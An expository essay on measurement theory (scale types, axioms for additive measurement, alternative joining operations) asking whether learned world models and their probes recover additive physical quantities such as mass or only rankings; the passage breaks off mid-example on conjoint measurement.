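# Can learned world models recover additive physical quantities, or only rankings?

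## The difference between holding an amount and holding a ranking

A world model is a learned system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state changes. Researchers build world models for robots, game-playing agents and video generation, mostly from neural networks. They usually don't tell the network which physical quantities to track. Instead, it learns to make predictions from observations. A network that predicts well what happens when objects collide or hang from springs may compute an internal number that rises with each object's mass. That number could encode the mass itself, so that adding the numbers for two objects gives the number for both together, or it could encode only which object is heavier.

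If a model represents objects of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms by the natural logarithms of their masses, its readings are 0, 0.69 and 1.10. These readings rank the objects correctly, but they don't add up as the masses do. The two lighter objects together weigh as much as the heaviest, while their readings sum to 0.69 rather than 1.10. Anyone who knew the readings were logarithms could recover the masses, but anyone who added them as if they were kilograms would get the wrong totals.

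The number in the example is a latent variable, meaning a number or vector that the model computes from observations and that does not appear in the data. A readout, also called a probe, is a function separate from the model that an investigator fits to map latent variables to a physical quantity. The exponential function would serve as a readout here, since it turns 0, 0.69 and 1.10 back into 1, 2 and 3.

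"World model" is a looser term than the other two. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) made it popular in modern machine learning with *World Models*, which describes an agent with a large network that learns a compressed representation of its environment and a small controller that learns to act using that representation. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) still found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The team's own definition centres on how physical states change, and the team warns that a video generator may produce realistic futures without preserving the hidden state behind them. Convincing pictures of a tilting balance are therefore weak evidence that a model holds masses. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term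 more narrowly, for a representation of the current state alone. They also require the readout to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, because a complicated enough function could work out the answer itself and so reveal little about the network.

### Scales and what survives a change of numbers

The vocabulary for telling rankings from amounts comes from a dispute about measuring human sensation. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether sensations such as loudness could be measured. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed, and one of them argued that a law about the intensity of sensations is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose own loudness scale was in dispute, answered the committee in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens,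 1946). He proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers preserve everything the measurement represents. Such a change is called a permissible transformation.

On an ordinal scale, any strictly increasing function can be applied to the numbers because it preserves their order. Mineral hardness is the standard example. The mineral that scratches another gets the higher number, so 1, 4 and 9 rank three minerals as well as 1, 2 and 3 do.

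An interval scale allows fewer changes to its numbers than a ranking does. One may multiply them all by a positive constant and add another constant, which amounts to choosing a unit and a zero. For example, temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second reading is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale used. But the gap between the two higher temperatures is twice the gap between the two lower ones on both scales.

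On a ratio scale, the only change allowed is multiplying every number by the same positive constant. Converting lengths from feet to inches, for example, multiplies them all by 12, and a plank that was twice as long as another still is. Mass is also on a ratio scale, so the 1, 2 and 3 in the example could be written as 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 grams. They could not be replaced with their natural logarithms, 0, 0.69 and 1.10, because the first two would no longer add up to the third.

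*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) turned this into a general rule. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it. A statement that is false under every such transformation is therefore still meaningful.

"The third object is heavier than the second" remains true on all three kinds of scale, because no increasing function can reverse an order. "The second object is twice as heavy as the first" remains true only on a ratio scale. Suppose the first two masses are 1 and 2. Adding 5 to each, which an interval scale permits, gives 6 and 7. Taking logarithms, which an ordinal scale permits, gives 0 and 0.69. The second number is not twice the first in either pair.

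If three objects have masses of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, the average mass of the lightest and heaviest equals the mass of the middle one. This stays true if we change the unit or the zero point, so an interval scale is enough for it. An increasing function preserves the ranking but can make the equality false. With natural logarithms, the lightest and heaviest average 0.55, which is below the middle value of 0.69. With squares, they average 5, which is above the middle value of 4. The statement "the average mass is 2", with no unit, fails even on a ratio scale, because the average in grams is 2,000.

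Unlike comparisons of averages, statements about sums can become false when the scale is shifted. Adding 5 to every mass turns the true statement 1 + 2 = 3 into the false statement 6 + 7 = 8. The shift enters twice on the left and once on the right, whereas in a comparison of averages it enters once on each side and cancels. An interval scale is therefore sufficient for comparing averages but too weak for totals. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether addition is allowed on a given scale depends on the whole statement in which it occurs.

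The rule has critics. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's types as a guide to which statistics an analyst may compute, and Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal numbers often leads to fruitful results. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, thought it far from clear when this kind of constancy is an adequate criterion of meaning. Suppes and Zinnes conceded that it may be necessary but not sufficient. Even as only a necessary condition, it rules out the error in the example, where someone adds logarithms and treats the sum as a mass.

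That error would be harmful in a goal. Suppose someone wants a machine to gather as much of a material as possible and writes the goal as the sum of the machine's latent readings. If the readings are natural logarithms of mass in kilograms, an object of half a kilogram reads −0.69. Every object lighter than a kilogram lowers the sum, so the machine does best to throw it away. If the readings were logarithms of grams, each would be 6.91 higher and the same object would be worth keeping. A goal about a total is not well defined until someone knows how the readings relate to the amounts.

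### Three possible findings about a latent variable

A study of a trained model could find that the raw latent variable is additive. Its values might be 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 for the three objects, and 1.2 for the two lighter objects together in one pan. The unit is unfamiliar, but sums, ratios and averages of these values are all meaningful.

It could also find that the latent variable adds after one fixed rescaling, meaning the same strictly increasing function applied to every value. For the logarithmic readings, that function is the exponential. For readings of 6, 7 and 8, it is subtracting 5. A logarithmic variable keeps all the information about the masses. A change of unit only shifts all its readings by the same amount (Suppes and Zinnes call this a difference scale), so a gap of 0.69 stands for a factor of two wherever it occurs. A network could even get the total right with both its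 inputs and its output in logarithms, by computing ln(e^0 + e^0.69), which is 1.10. It would then be adding masses, although the raw readings don't add.

The latent variable may instead carry only order. For example, it might read 0, 0.69 and 1.10 for the three objects in bright light and 1, 4 and 9 in dim light. Both lists rank the objects correctly, but a strictly increasing function always gives different results for different readings, so none can convert both the 0 and the 1 to one kilogram. Similarly, the reading for the two lighter objects together might be 1.02 when the lightest goes into the pan first and 1.25 when it goes in second. Their total mass is the same either way, but no strictly increasing function can convert both readings to that total. With order alone, it also makes no sense to say that a model's estimate of a mass is off by five percent. The chapter *Construction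 of Numerical Functions*, in the first volume of the textbook *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), explains that this is true of ordinal scales in general, because percentage error needs the uniqueness of a ratio scale and order supplies no suitable notion of approximation.

Readings that add after a rescaling differ less than they seem to from readings that carry only order. For any three readings in the right order, some increasing function maps them to 1, 2 and 3. More generally, if the readings for all objects and all piles of objects follow one strictly increasing function of mass, then inverting that function recovers the masses, which add. Finding a rescaling that fits therefore shows very little if researchers already have the true masses. The result is informative if they fix the rescaling using some objects and it then gives the right sums for combinations they didn't use to choose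 it.

Suppes and Zinnes explain that numbers alone are never enough to determine their scale type. We also need to know which relations among the measured objects the numbers represent. For mass, these include how a balance responds when two objects share a pan, and the axioms for addition state the rules that combining objects this way must follow.

### What a readout recovers and what the predictions use

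The linear readout used in many studies can make these findings hard to tell apart. It multiplies the latent variable by a constant and adds another constant. The best straight line from 0, 0.69 and 1.10 to the true masses of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms predicts 0.94, 2.17 and 2.89 kilograms. That accounts for about 98 percent of the variance, which would look like excellent evidence that the model holds mass on a linear scale. But the same line predicts 7 kilograms for a 30-kilogram object. A logarithm is nearly straight over a narrow range of masses, so a good linear fit there is only weak evidence of a linear scale.

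Suppes and Zinnes discuss instruments such as the kitchen spring scale, whose pointer gives weights because somebody calibrated the spring against known weights. Similarly, a readout gives outputs on a ratio scale because the investigator fitted it to masses on a ratio scale, whether or not anything in the model is additive.

Finally, a model may contain information that it does not use in its predictions. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal state has two parts. One part represents the world accurately, but the later layers use only the other. A probe fitted to the accurate part would succeed, yet changing that part would not affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that an accurate probe does not show that the probed property matters to the model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability,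 and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) also distinguish the information present in a network from the information it uses.

A model can use a latent variable and still use only part of the information in it. Suppose a model's latent readings for three objects are 0, 0.69 and 1.10, and its later layers predict which way a balance tips, with one object in each pan, by checking which reading is larger. An investigator could recover all three masses exactly with an exponential readout, but the model's predictions depend only on the ranking. Replacing the readings with 1, 4 and 9 would leave every prediction unchanged. Only a prediction such as how far a spring stretches, or which way the balance tips with two objects in one pan, could depend on more than the ranking.

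## The axioms that make addition meaningful

An equal-arm balance with one object in each pan shows which is heavier, which is enough to rank objects by weight. Whether their weights can be added depends on how the balance tips when objects share a pan.

A joining operation, called concatenation in the literature, physically combines two things into one thing that has the same attribute. Putting two objects in one pan is an example, and laying two rods end to end is the joining operation for length. An extensive structure is a set of things with an ordering and a joining operation that satisfy the axioms for additive measurement.

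Hermann von Helmholtz began the modern theory in 1887. As Narens and Luce recount, he noticed that mass and length have the same structure as the positive numbers with their order and addition, and he listed physical assumptions under which numbers can represent that order and addition. Otto Hölder published an improved version in 1901. In 1951 Patrick Suppes tried to repair two defects in it. Hölder had treated "equal in mass" as if it meant "identical", although two different stones can have the same mass. His axioms also held only for collections with an object for every positive number, whereas the masses in a real collection might all be whole multiples of one unit. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gathered this work and much else in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* in 1971.

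### Five rules for a balance

Suppes (2009), in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, gives a compact set of axioms about a collection of objects, the relation "at least as heavy as", and a joining operation. Here a ∘ b is the load with a beneath b in one pan. Two loads are equivalent if each is at least as heavy as the other, meaning the balance stays level. Every pile also counts as an object, and any two objects can be joined.

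Weak order means that any two objects can be compared on the balance and that the comparisons are transitive. If a is at least as heavy as b, and b is at least as heavy as c, then a is at least as heavy as c. A crude balance can violate transitivity. Suppose it tips only for differences of more than one gram, and three pebbles weigh 100, 100.6 and 101.2 grams. The lightest pebble balances the middle one, and the middle one balances the heaviest, but the heaviest outweighs the lightest. No assignment of numbers can represent these results, because pebbles that balance must get equal numbers, which would make all three numbers equal, while the heaviest pebble must get a larger number than the lightest.

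Weak associativity means that a ∘ (b ∘ c) is equivalent to (a ∘ b) ∘ c, so grouping makes no difference. Averaging doesn't have this property. The average of 2 and 4 is 3, and averaging that with 8 gives 5.5, but averaging 2 with the average of 4 and 8 gives 4. Without associativity, "three copies of a" would have no definite weight, so nobody could measure by counting copies.

Monotonicity means that adding the same object to both pans never changes the result of the weighing. This could fail if a lump of chalk is slightly heavier than a glass marble and an equal dish of vinegar is added to each pan. The vinegar dissolves the chalk and carbon dioxide escapes, so the chalk's pan may end up lighter. Additive numbers can't describe this, because adding the same number to both sides of an inequality never reverses it.

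Positivity requires a ∘ b to be heavier than a alone. In air, a stone tied to a helium balloon weighs less than the stone alone, which is one reason Narens and Luce specify a balance in a vacuum. Suppes lists positivity separately because an additive scale can exist without it, though some objects then get zero or negative numbers.

The Archimedean axiom states that any difference in weight, however small, will make up for any other if it is repeated enough times. More exactly, if a is heavier than b, then for any objects c and d there is a whole number n such that n copies of a together with c are at least as heavy as n copies of b together with d. Suppose a weighs 1.01 grams, b 1 gram, c 1 gram and d 101 grams. The difference between c and d is 100 grams, and each copy of a weighs 0.01 grams more than a copy of b, so 10,000 copies of each are enough.

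An ordering can satisfy the other four axioms and still violate the Archimedean axiom. Suppose a collector ranks piles of gold bars and sand by the number of bars, and counts grains of sand only to break ties. Combining piles is associative, monotonic and positive under this ranking, but no quantity of sand outranks a single bar. Adding a grain always improves a pile, so an additive scale would have to assign every grain the same positive number. Enough grains would then add up to more than the number for a bar, so no additive scale of real numbers can preserve this order.

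The axioms imply that a ∘ b and b ∘ a weigh the same, so the list doesn't include this as a separate rule. They guarantee an additive scale, and φ(a) + φ(b) doesn't depend on the order of the terms. The earlier example, where the readings depended on which object went into the pan first, therefore violates at least one of the axioms.

### Building the scale from copies

To measure an object x, an experimenter picks a unit u and needs copies of both. A copy is any other object that balances the original. Suppes describes a way to compare two objects that works even if the arms of the balance are unequal. The experimenter balances one object with sand, then puts the other in its place. If the same sand balances both, they have equal mass.

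Joining copies of the unit gives loads of one unit, two units, three units and so on. Measurement theorists call this series a standard sequence. The centimetre marks on a ruler form one for length. The experimenter then finds where a pile of copies of x falls in the sequence of loads.

If 10 copies of x are heavier than 26 units and lighter than 27, then x weighs between 2.6 and 2.7 units. If 100 copies fall between 267 and 268 units, x weighs between 2.67 and 2.68. In general, if n copies fall between m and m + 1 units, the ratio of x to the unit lies between m/n and (m + 1)/n. That range has a width of 1/n, so enough copies determine the ratio to any desired precision.

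This procedure relies on each axiom. Associativity ensures that 100 copies of x make the same load however they are grouped. The Archimedean axiom ensures that some number of units outweighs the copies, and positivity ensures that any larger number does too, so there is only one crossing point. Monotonicity and transitivity keep the results consistent. If 10 copies outweigh 26 units, then 100 copies must outweigh 260. If the 100 copies had fallen between 255 and 256 units, the experimenter would know that some axiom had failed or that the copies did not match x exactly.

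Suppes turned this into a definition in 1951. His definition uses every fraction m/n for which n copies of x are no heavier than m units. In the example, these include 27/10 and 268/100. The number for x is the greatest lower bound of these fractions, the largest number that none of them falls below.

These numbers add. Suppose 100 copies of another object, y, weigh between 141 and 142 units. Putting all 200 objects in one pan gives 100 copies of x ∘ y, which must weigh between 408 and 410 units. The number for x ∘ y is therefore between 4.08 and 4.10, and so is the sum of the numbers for x and y. With n copies, both lie in the same range of width 2/n. This width shrinks to zero as n grows, so the two must be equal.

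The assigned numbers also preserve order. If x is heavier than y, the Archimedean axiom guarantees that for some n, n copies of x outweigh n copies of y by at least two units, so x and y can't have the same number, however close their weights are.

A representation theorem is a proof that things satisfying given axioms can be assigned numbers that mirror their relations. In the version that Suppes gives, a collection satisfies the axioms other than positivity if and only if there is a function φ with two properties:

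- a is at least as heavy as b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b)
- φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

If positivity also holds, every number is positive. Because of the "only if", the existence of an additive scale implies all of the axioms. The stronger axioms descended from Hölder's included restricted solvability, which requires that some third object always fits in the gap between two unequal objects. Narens and Luce call this a structural axiom because it excludes some collections that have additive scales. Roberts and Luce showed in 1968 that restricted solvability is unnecessary if the Archimedean axiom is restated in terms of differences.

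### Why only the unit is left open

A uniqueness theorem identifies which other assignments of numbers would work equally well. For extensive structures, its proof uses the same piles of copies as the construction of the original assignment.

Suppose φ and ψ are both additive and order-preserving, and all their values are positive. For any object x and any number n, suppose the balance places n copies of x between m and m + 1 copies of the unit u. Because φ is additive and preserves order, nφ(x) lies between mφ(u) and (m + 1)φ(u). Dividing by nφ(u) puts the ratio φ(x)/φ(u) between m/n and (m + 1)/n. The ratio ψ(x)/ψ(u) lies between the same fractions, since the result on the balance doesn't depend on either assignment. The two ratios therefore differ by at most 1/n for every n, so they are equal. Writing α for ψ(u)/φ(u) gives ψ(x) = αφ(x) for every object x. Conversely, multiplying every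 value of φ by any positive α preserves both order and sums.

Suppes argued by contradiction. If one assignment gave x a weight of 2.670 units and another gave it 2.674, then 1,000 copies of x would be lighter than 2,672 units under the first and heavier under the second, but a balance can show only one of these results.

This is why mass has a ratio scale. Even a careful weighing with metric weights does not determine the unit. Suppes gives the example of a chemist who finds that a sample of ferric salt weighs 1.679 grams. The weighing establishes only the ratio of the sample to one particular weight, and the manufacturer's certificate adds only the ratio of that weight to a standard kilogram near Paris.

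Order alone allows far more assignments, because any numbers that rank the objects correctly by mass will do. If the numbers must also add, any function f that turns one valid assignment into another has to satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for the masses in the collection. Squaring fails because it turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9, and 1 + 4 is not 9. The uniqueness theorem rules out every function except multiplication by a positive constant.

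Luce and Narens (1981) consider ordinal scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement", and point out that even the derivative of a quantity changes when we transform its values in ways that preserve their order. For example, a heap that grows from 1 to 2 to 3 kilograms over equal periods is growing steadily, but its growth speeds up if we square those numbers and slows down if we take their logarithms. If we have only a ranking of heaps, none of these descriptions is more correct than the others.

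### Readings that combine by another rule

The uniqueness theorem assumes that joining corresponds to addition. The logarithmic readings discussed earlier, like many other rescalings, keep all the information about mass but combine by a rule other than addition.

Let m be an additive measure of mass, let f be a strictly increasing function, and let h = f(m) be the reading that someone actually sees. Since f is strictly increasing, it has an inverse f⁻¹ that turns readings back into masses. Then

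h(a ∘ b) = f(m(a ∘ b)) = f(m(a) + m(b)) = f(f⁻¹(h(a)) + f⁻¹(h(b))).

So two readings x and y combine into f(f⁻¹(x) + f⁻¹(y)). The rule converts both readings to masses, adds the masses and converts the sum back. Here are four rescalings of objects with masses of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, where joining the two lighter objects should give the reading for the heaviest:

| Reading | Values for 1, 2 and 3 kg | Rule for combining x and y | Rule applied to the lighter two | Plain sum of their readings |
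|---|---|---|---|---|
| m + 5 | 6, 7, 8 | x + y − 5 | 8 | 13 |
| m² | 1, 4, 9 | x + 2√(xy) + y | 9 | 5 |
| ln m | 0, 0.69, 1.10 | ln(eˣ + eʸ) | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| eᵐ | 2.72, 7.39, 20.09 | xy | 20.09 | 10.11 |

With exponential readings, joining objects multiplies their numbers. Suppes sees no mathematical reason to prefer addition to multiplication here, though addition is easier to calculate with. He illustrates this by matching each whole number n with 2ⁿ, so that adding whole numbers corresponds exactly to multiplying powers of two.

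The rule for combining readings affects which transformations of them are permissible. If readings are exponential in mass and must still combine by multiplication after a change of units, switching from kilograms to pounds raises each reading to the power of about 2.2. The ratio of two such readings is then not meaningful, although the ratio of their logarithms is. Saying that readings are on a ratio scale therefore presupposes a rule for combining them.

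A standard sequence, made by combining identical copies of an object, can reveal an unknown rescaling f. If f is logarithmic, the readings for one, two, three and four copies of a one-kilogram object are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. These readings give the values of f, with mass counted in copies. Someone who knows how many copies each load contains can make this table without knowing the mass of a copy in kilograms, then use it to predict the readings for other loads. The same reasoning applies to a variable inside a network if the same f applies to every load.

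A rule for combining two readings can be a rescaling of addition only if it is associative, gives the same result in either order, and gives a larger result when either reading grows. Averaging is not associative, so no rescaling can turn it into addition.

### Finite collections and small gaps

The axioms above assume that any two objects can be joined, including piles of objects already joined. With positivity, this requires infinitely many objects, because u, 2u, 3u and so on are all different. Suppes raised this objection to his own system in 1951, saying that it flagrantly violated the obvious finite limits of empirical measurement. Narens and Luce add that pan balances collapse under large loads and that rods need a flat platform, which must be finite.

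In 1969 Luce and Marley proposed a theory in which only some pairs of objects can be joined. Its main condition, as Luce and Suppes give it in *Representational Measurement Theory*, is that if a can be joined with b, then c can be joined with d whenever c is no heavier than a and d is no heavier than b. A balance with a maximum load satisfies this. An experimenter who can't pile up 100 copies of a heavy object can get the same precision by comparing the object with many copies of a smaller unit. The theory also covers quantities with a natural maximum, such as probability, which adds for events that can't happen together but never exceeds 1.

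Using smaller and smaller units raises a separate problem, because restricted solvability requires objects lighter than any given limit. Under this axiom, if a is heavier than b, there is some c so light that b and c together still weigh less than a. A box of whole-gram weights fails this condition, since adding any of them to a 2-gram weight gives at least 3 grams, which is not less than the next weight up. Falmagne (1975), in *A Set of Independent Axioms For Positive Hölder Systems*, calls the assumption of infinitely small objects "neither necessary nor reasonable" and proves a representation theorem for a system that avoids it.

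One can also start with a finite set of weights, as Luce and Suppes do. They take objects that all balance one another and assign to each pile the number of objects in it. Joining two piles that share no object adds these numbers. An additive assignment is unique up to the choice of unit. If f and f* are two such assignments and a is any single object, a pile of n equal objects gets n times f(a) from one and n times f*(a) from the other, so the ratio of the two values is f(a)/f*(a) whatever the size of the pile.

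Suppes gives axioms for a slightly more general finite case. Loads are sets of objects, and whenever one load is at least as heavy as another, some further load makes up the difference exactly. He shows that every object then weighs either one fixed unit or nothing. This excludes most collections of objects people would want to weigh, but it describes a good set of standard weights. Making such a set takes great skill, which Suppes thinks no manual could fully teach. The axioms are useful here for checking whether weights meant to be equal really are.

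Objects from outside the box get a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact number, so additivity gives only a range for their combined weight. If one stone weighs between 2 and 3 units and another between 1 and 2, together they weigh between 3 and 5. A finer box narrows the bounds.

Even without standard weights, we can learn much more from a few joint comparisons than from a ranking. Suppose z is heavier than y, and y is heavier than x. From that alone, z could be 1.01 times or 1,000 times as heavy as y. But if x and y together outweigh z, then z must be less than twice as heavy as y, because x is lighter than y. Finite data can therefore narrow the range of possible ratios, and more comparisons bring us closer to the theorem's exact ratio scale.

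### Is there a physical reason for the Archimedean axiom?

The Archimedean axiom is difficult to test. If 1,000 copies of a small object fail to outweigh a large one, 1,001 copies might succeed, so no finite experiment can refute the claim that some number of copies would outweigh it. Success with one pair of objects also doesn't prove that the axiom holds for other pairs. *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms* (Narens, 1974) concludes that nobody can verify the axiom empirically except in trivial cases.

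The other axioms cannot replace it either. Narens considers axioms written in a standard logical language that can refer to "three copies" or "a thousand copies" but cannot express "some finite number of copies". If such axioms allow collections in which the number of copies required is as large as one likes, a basic theorem of logic shows that they also allow a collection in which no finite number is enough, like the gold and sand.

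Narens's remedy is to use the nonstandard real numbers, which extend the ordinary real numbers to include infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If a gold bar counts as 1 and a grain of sand as a positive infinitesimal ε, a pile of 2 bars and 500 grains gets 2 + 500ε. These numbers add, and they rank the piles as the collector does. Every finite nonstandard number is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number, in this case 2, so rounding to ordinary numbers loses only infinitesimal differences.

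Mundy (1987), in *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms*, goes further and finds no physical basis for postulating the Archimedean axiom at all. Mundy uses weak measurement, in which a heavier object may get the same number as a lighter one but never a smaller number. The pile of 2 bars and 500 grains then gets 2, and all sand gets 0. Mundy derives both the existence and the uniqueness of physical scales this way, without the axiom. A companion paper, *Extensive measurement and ratio functions*, supports the view that weak measurement is the more natural model of physical scales.

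Uniqueness survives because the squeeze between m/n and (m + 1)/n needs only numbers that add and never reverse the order. If x is so small that no number of copies reaches one unit, then m is 0 for every n and x gets the number 0. Giving up the axiom therefore changes little in practice. The ratios of ordinary weights stay the same, and the only added differences are too small for any finite number of copies to reveal.

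### Balances that make mistakes

The other defect that Suppes admitted in 1951 is more serious for real data. Weak order requires a perfectly sensitive instrument, but any actual balance fails to register differences below some limit. He thought the standard theory would need rather profound changes to account for this.

Insensitivity also interferes with monotonicity. The crude balance described earlier stays level with pebbles of 100 and 100.6 grams, but tips with two copies of each, which weigh 200 and 201.2 grams. By the axioms, objects that balance singly must also balance in pairs. An experimenter can weigh several copies at once to detect differences that single weighings miss, as long as the balance doesn't become less sensitive under heavier loads. The failure also means that a level balance is weaker evidence that two weights are equal than a tipped balance is that they differ.

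Repeated weighings of the same loads may also disagree. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Extensive Measurement* (1980), Falmagne replaced the fixed result of comparing two loads with a probability that one will outweigh the other. The masses still add exactly, and the probability depends on them through an increasing function. Falmagne examined two forms of the theory, one based on the difference between the masses and one on their ratio.

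The assumption about error affects what counts as a violation of additivity. Suppose a balance tips towards a 101-gram load against a 100-gram load in 70 percent of weighings. If only the difference matters, adding 100 grams to each pan should leave the figure at 70 percent. If the ratio matters, the figure should drop towards 50 percent, and it would take 202 grams against 200 to restore it. A drop is therefore evidence against additivity under the first assumption, but additivity predicts it under the second. Telling the two predictions apart takes many weighings, because when the true rate is 70 percent, the rate observed in 100 weighings typically varies by 4 or 5 percentage points through chance.

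## Different joining operations, and quantities that cannot be joined

The axioms for addition apply to a collection of objects together with one way of joining them. For weights on a balance, the obvious way is to put them in the same pan. But people can join many other things in more than one way, and the choice determines which numbers add.

### Rods, resistors and velocities

Two rods of 3 and 4 metres laid end to end reach 7 metres. If they instead meet at a right angle, a new rod spanning the gap between their free ends is 5 metres long, by Pythagoras's theorem. This way of joining adds the squares of the lengths (9 + 16 = 25) rather than the lengths themselves.

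Right-angle joining satisfies the same axioms as end-to-end joining. The new rod is longer than either original, and lengthening an original lengthens the new rod. Grouping makes no difference, since three rods give √(a² + b² + c²) whichever pair the carpenter joins first. Copies of a one-metre rod form a standard sequence of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 metres, so someone who measures by counting copies assigns these rods the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both ways of joining rank all rods in the same order, but a two-metre rod gets twice the number of a one-metre rod under end-to-end joining and four times the number under right-angle joining.

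Engineers join electrical resistors in series or in parallel. In series, the current flows through one resistor and then the other, and their resistances add, so 3 ohms and 6 ohms make 9 ohms. In parallel, the current divides between them, and their conductances add. Conductance is 1 divided by resistance, so the pair has a conductance of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 and a resistance of 2 ohms. The average also depends on which quantity we add. The mean of the two resistances is 4.5 ohms, but a resistor with the mean of the two conductances has a resistance of 4 ohms. A 4.2-ohm resistor therefore has below-average resistance by the first calculation and above-average resistance by the second.

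For velocities along a line, the rule comes from special relativity. Suppose a spaceship passes a station at half the speed of light, written 0.5c, and launches a probe forwards at 0.5c as measured from the ship. If u and v are the two velocities, the station measures the probe's velocity as

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

which is 1c divided by 1.25, or 0.8c. Some increasing function of velocity must still add, because velocities below that of light satisfy the axioms. To find it, consider the ratio (c + v)/(c − v), which is 3 for 0.5c and 9 for 0.8c. These ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Physicists call half the natural logarithm of this ratio the rapidity. It is 0.549 for 0.5c and 1.099 for 0.8c, which is twice as much apart from rounding.

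Physicists nevertheless describe most motion by velocity because, as Narens and Luce explain, velocity is proportional to distance divided by time and rapidity is not. Luce (1996), in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory*, concludes more generally that scientists who have an additive scale need not use it if another scale fits better with related quantities.

At everyday speeds the two rules give almost identical results. When someone throws a ball forwards at 30 metres per second from a train moving at 30 metres per second, the relativistic result is less than a trillionth of a metre per second below 60. If a world model learned only from videos of trains and balls, its training data would therefore provide no practical evidence favouring either rule.

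### Is the joining operation a matter of convention?

The philosopher Brian Ellis argued in the 1960s that we avoid measuring length by right-angle joining only for convenience and simplicity. In the units for this method, called dinches, rods of 2 and 3 inches measure 4 and 9. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky agreed that right-angle joining was an alternative operation for length. Bozin (1998), in *Alternative combining operations in extensive measurement*, argues instead that a quantity can have only one joining operation.

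Bozin had argued this in a dissertation, *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* (1993). On some theories of measurement, the joining operation is the only conclusive way to tell one extensive quantity from another. If so, changing the operation changes the quantity being measured. Joining rods at right angles would then not measure length, though it may well measure something else. A good candidate is the area of a square with the rod as its side. Electrical engineers also treat resistance and conductance as two quantities with separate units, the ohm and the siemens, although each determines the other.

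The dissertation's second argument is that even if dinches measure length, they would be a bad choice, because they violate the invariance principles of present science and it isn't clear that any replacement principles would explain the phenomena as well. For example, a ball rolling steadily at one inch per second is 1, 4 and 9 dinches from its starting point after one, two and three seconds. Between one and two seconds, its distance from the start grows by 3 dinches. But measured from the ball's position at one second, its distance grows by only 1 dinch in the same period. The simple law that a free ball covers equal distances in equal times no longer holds. A defender of Ellis can restore it by taking square roots before subtracting, but this amounts to converting back to inches.

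Ellis's view resembles an older tradition called conventionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces it to Ernst Mach, who noted that different liquids in thermometers expand at different rates as they warm. Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people choose one as the standard. Percy Bridgman went further in 1927 and identified each concept with the operations used to measure it, so length measured with rulers and length measured with light pulses would strictly be two concepts. Bozin's first argument has a similar consequence for the two ways of joining rods. Critics objected that Bridgman's view multiplies concepts needlessly.

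Realists hold that quantities have a structure whether or not anyone measures them. Chris Swoyer argued in 1987 that one length can be the sum of two others even if nobody lays two rods of those lengths end to end, and that this explains why rods behave so regularly when somebody does. Realists can also easily explain why scientists speak of measurement error and why different instruments tend to agree. These are good reasons to think that a rod's length doesn't depend on our procedures.

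These are weaker reasons for thinking that only one operation corresponds to addition. If lengths exist independently of us, it is also true independently of us that lengths of 3, 4 and 5 metres form a right-angled triangle. A realist might reply that rods laid end to end make up the whole longer rod, whereas the carpenter's new rod contains neither of the originals. This reply doesn't work for resistors, because both circuits contain the same two resistors. Jo Wolff's more recent realist theory, as the encyclopedia describes it, does not make being a quantity depend on any particular joining operation.

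Both sides accept that lengths add when things are joined end to end and that squared lengths add when they are joined at right angles. They disagree about whether to call the result one quantity on two scales or two quantities. Either way, whether a variable adds depends on how the things are joined.

### Attributes that average or can't be joined

Some things can be joined even though no scale for the attribute is additive. For example, mixing equal amounts of a gas at 10 and 20 degrees gives 15 degrees. Averaging isn't associative, but it obeys a weaker rule called bisymmetry. Take four equal samples at 10, 20, 30 and 60 degrees, mixed in two rounds. Pairing 10 with 20 and 30 with 60 gives 15 and 45, which mix to 30. Pairing 10 with 30 and 20 with 60 gives 20 and 40, which also mix to 30. Narens and Luce credit Pfanzagl (1959) with axioms that are based on this rule and lead to an interval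 scale.

Luce and Suppes note that density has no joining operation to start from, since two identical pieces of lead together are exactly as dense as one. The British committee that investigated loudness in the 1930s had considered the lack of such an operation in psychology a fundamental obstacle to measurement. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, showed how to construct a scale without one, using the order of things that vary in two factors. This method is called additive conjoint measurement. Luce and Suppes find a partial forerunner in Archimedes, whose axioms for a balance with unequal arms concern both the weights and their distances from the pivot.

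Momentum is a good physical example, because its two factors are mass and velocity. Two carts roll towards each other on a smooth, level track, collide and stick together. They then move in the direction in which the cart with more momentum was travelling, or stop if the two momenta were equal. An experimenter can therefore rank combinations of cart and speed without measuring either factor. Suppose there are three carts and three speeds, and the ranks from least to most momentum are:

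| | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cart | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Middle cart | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Heavy cart | 4 | 7 | 9 |

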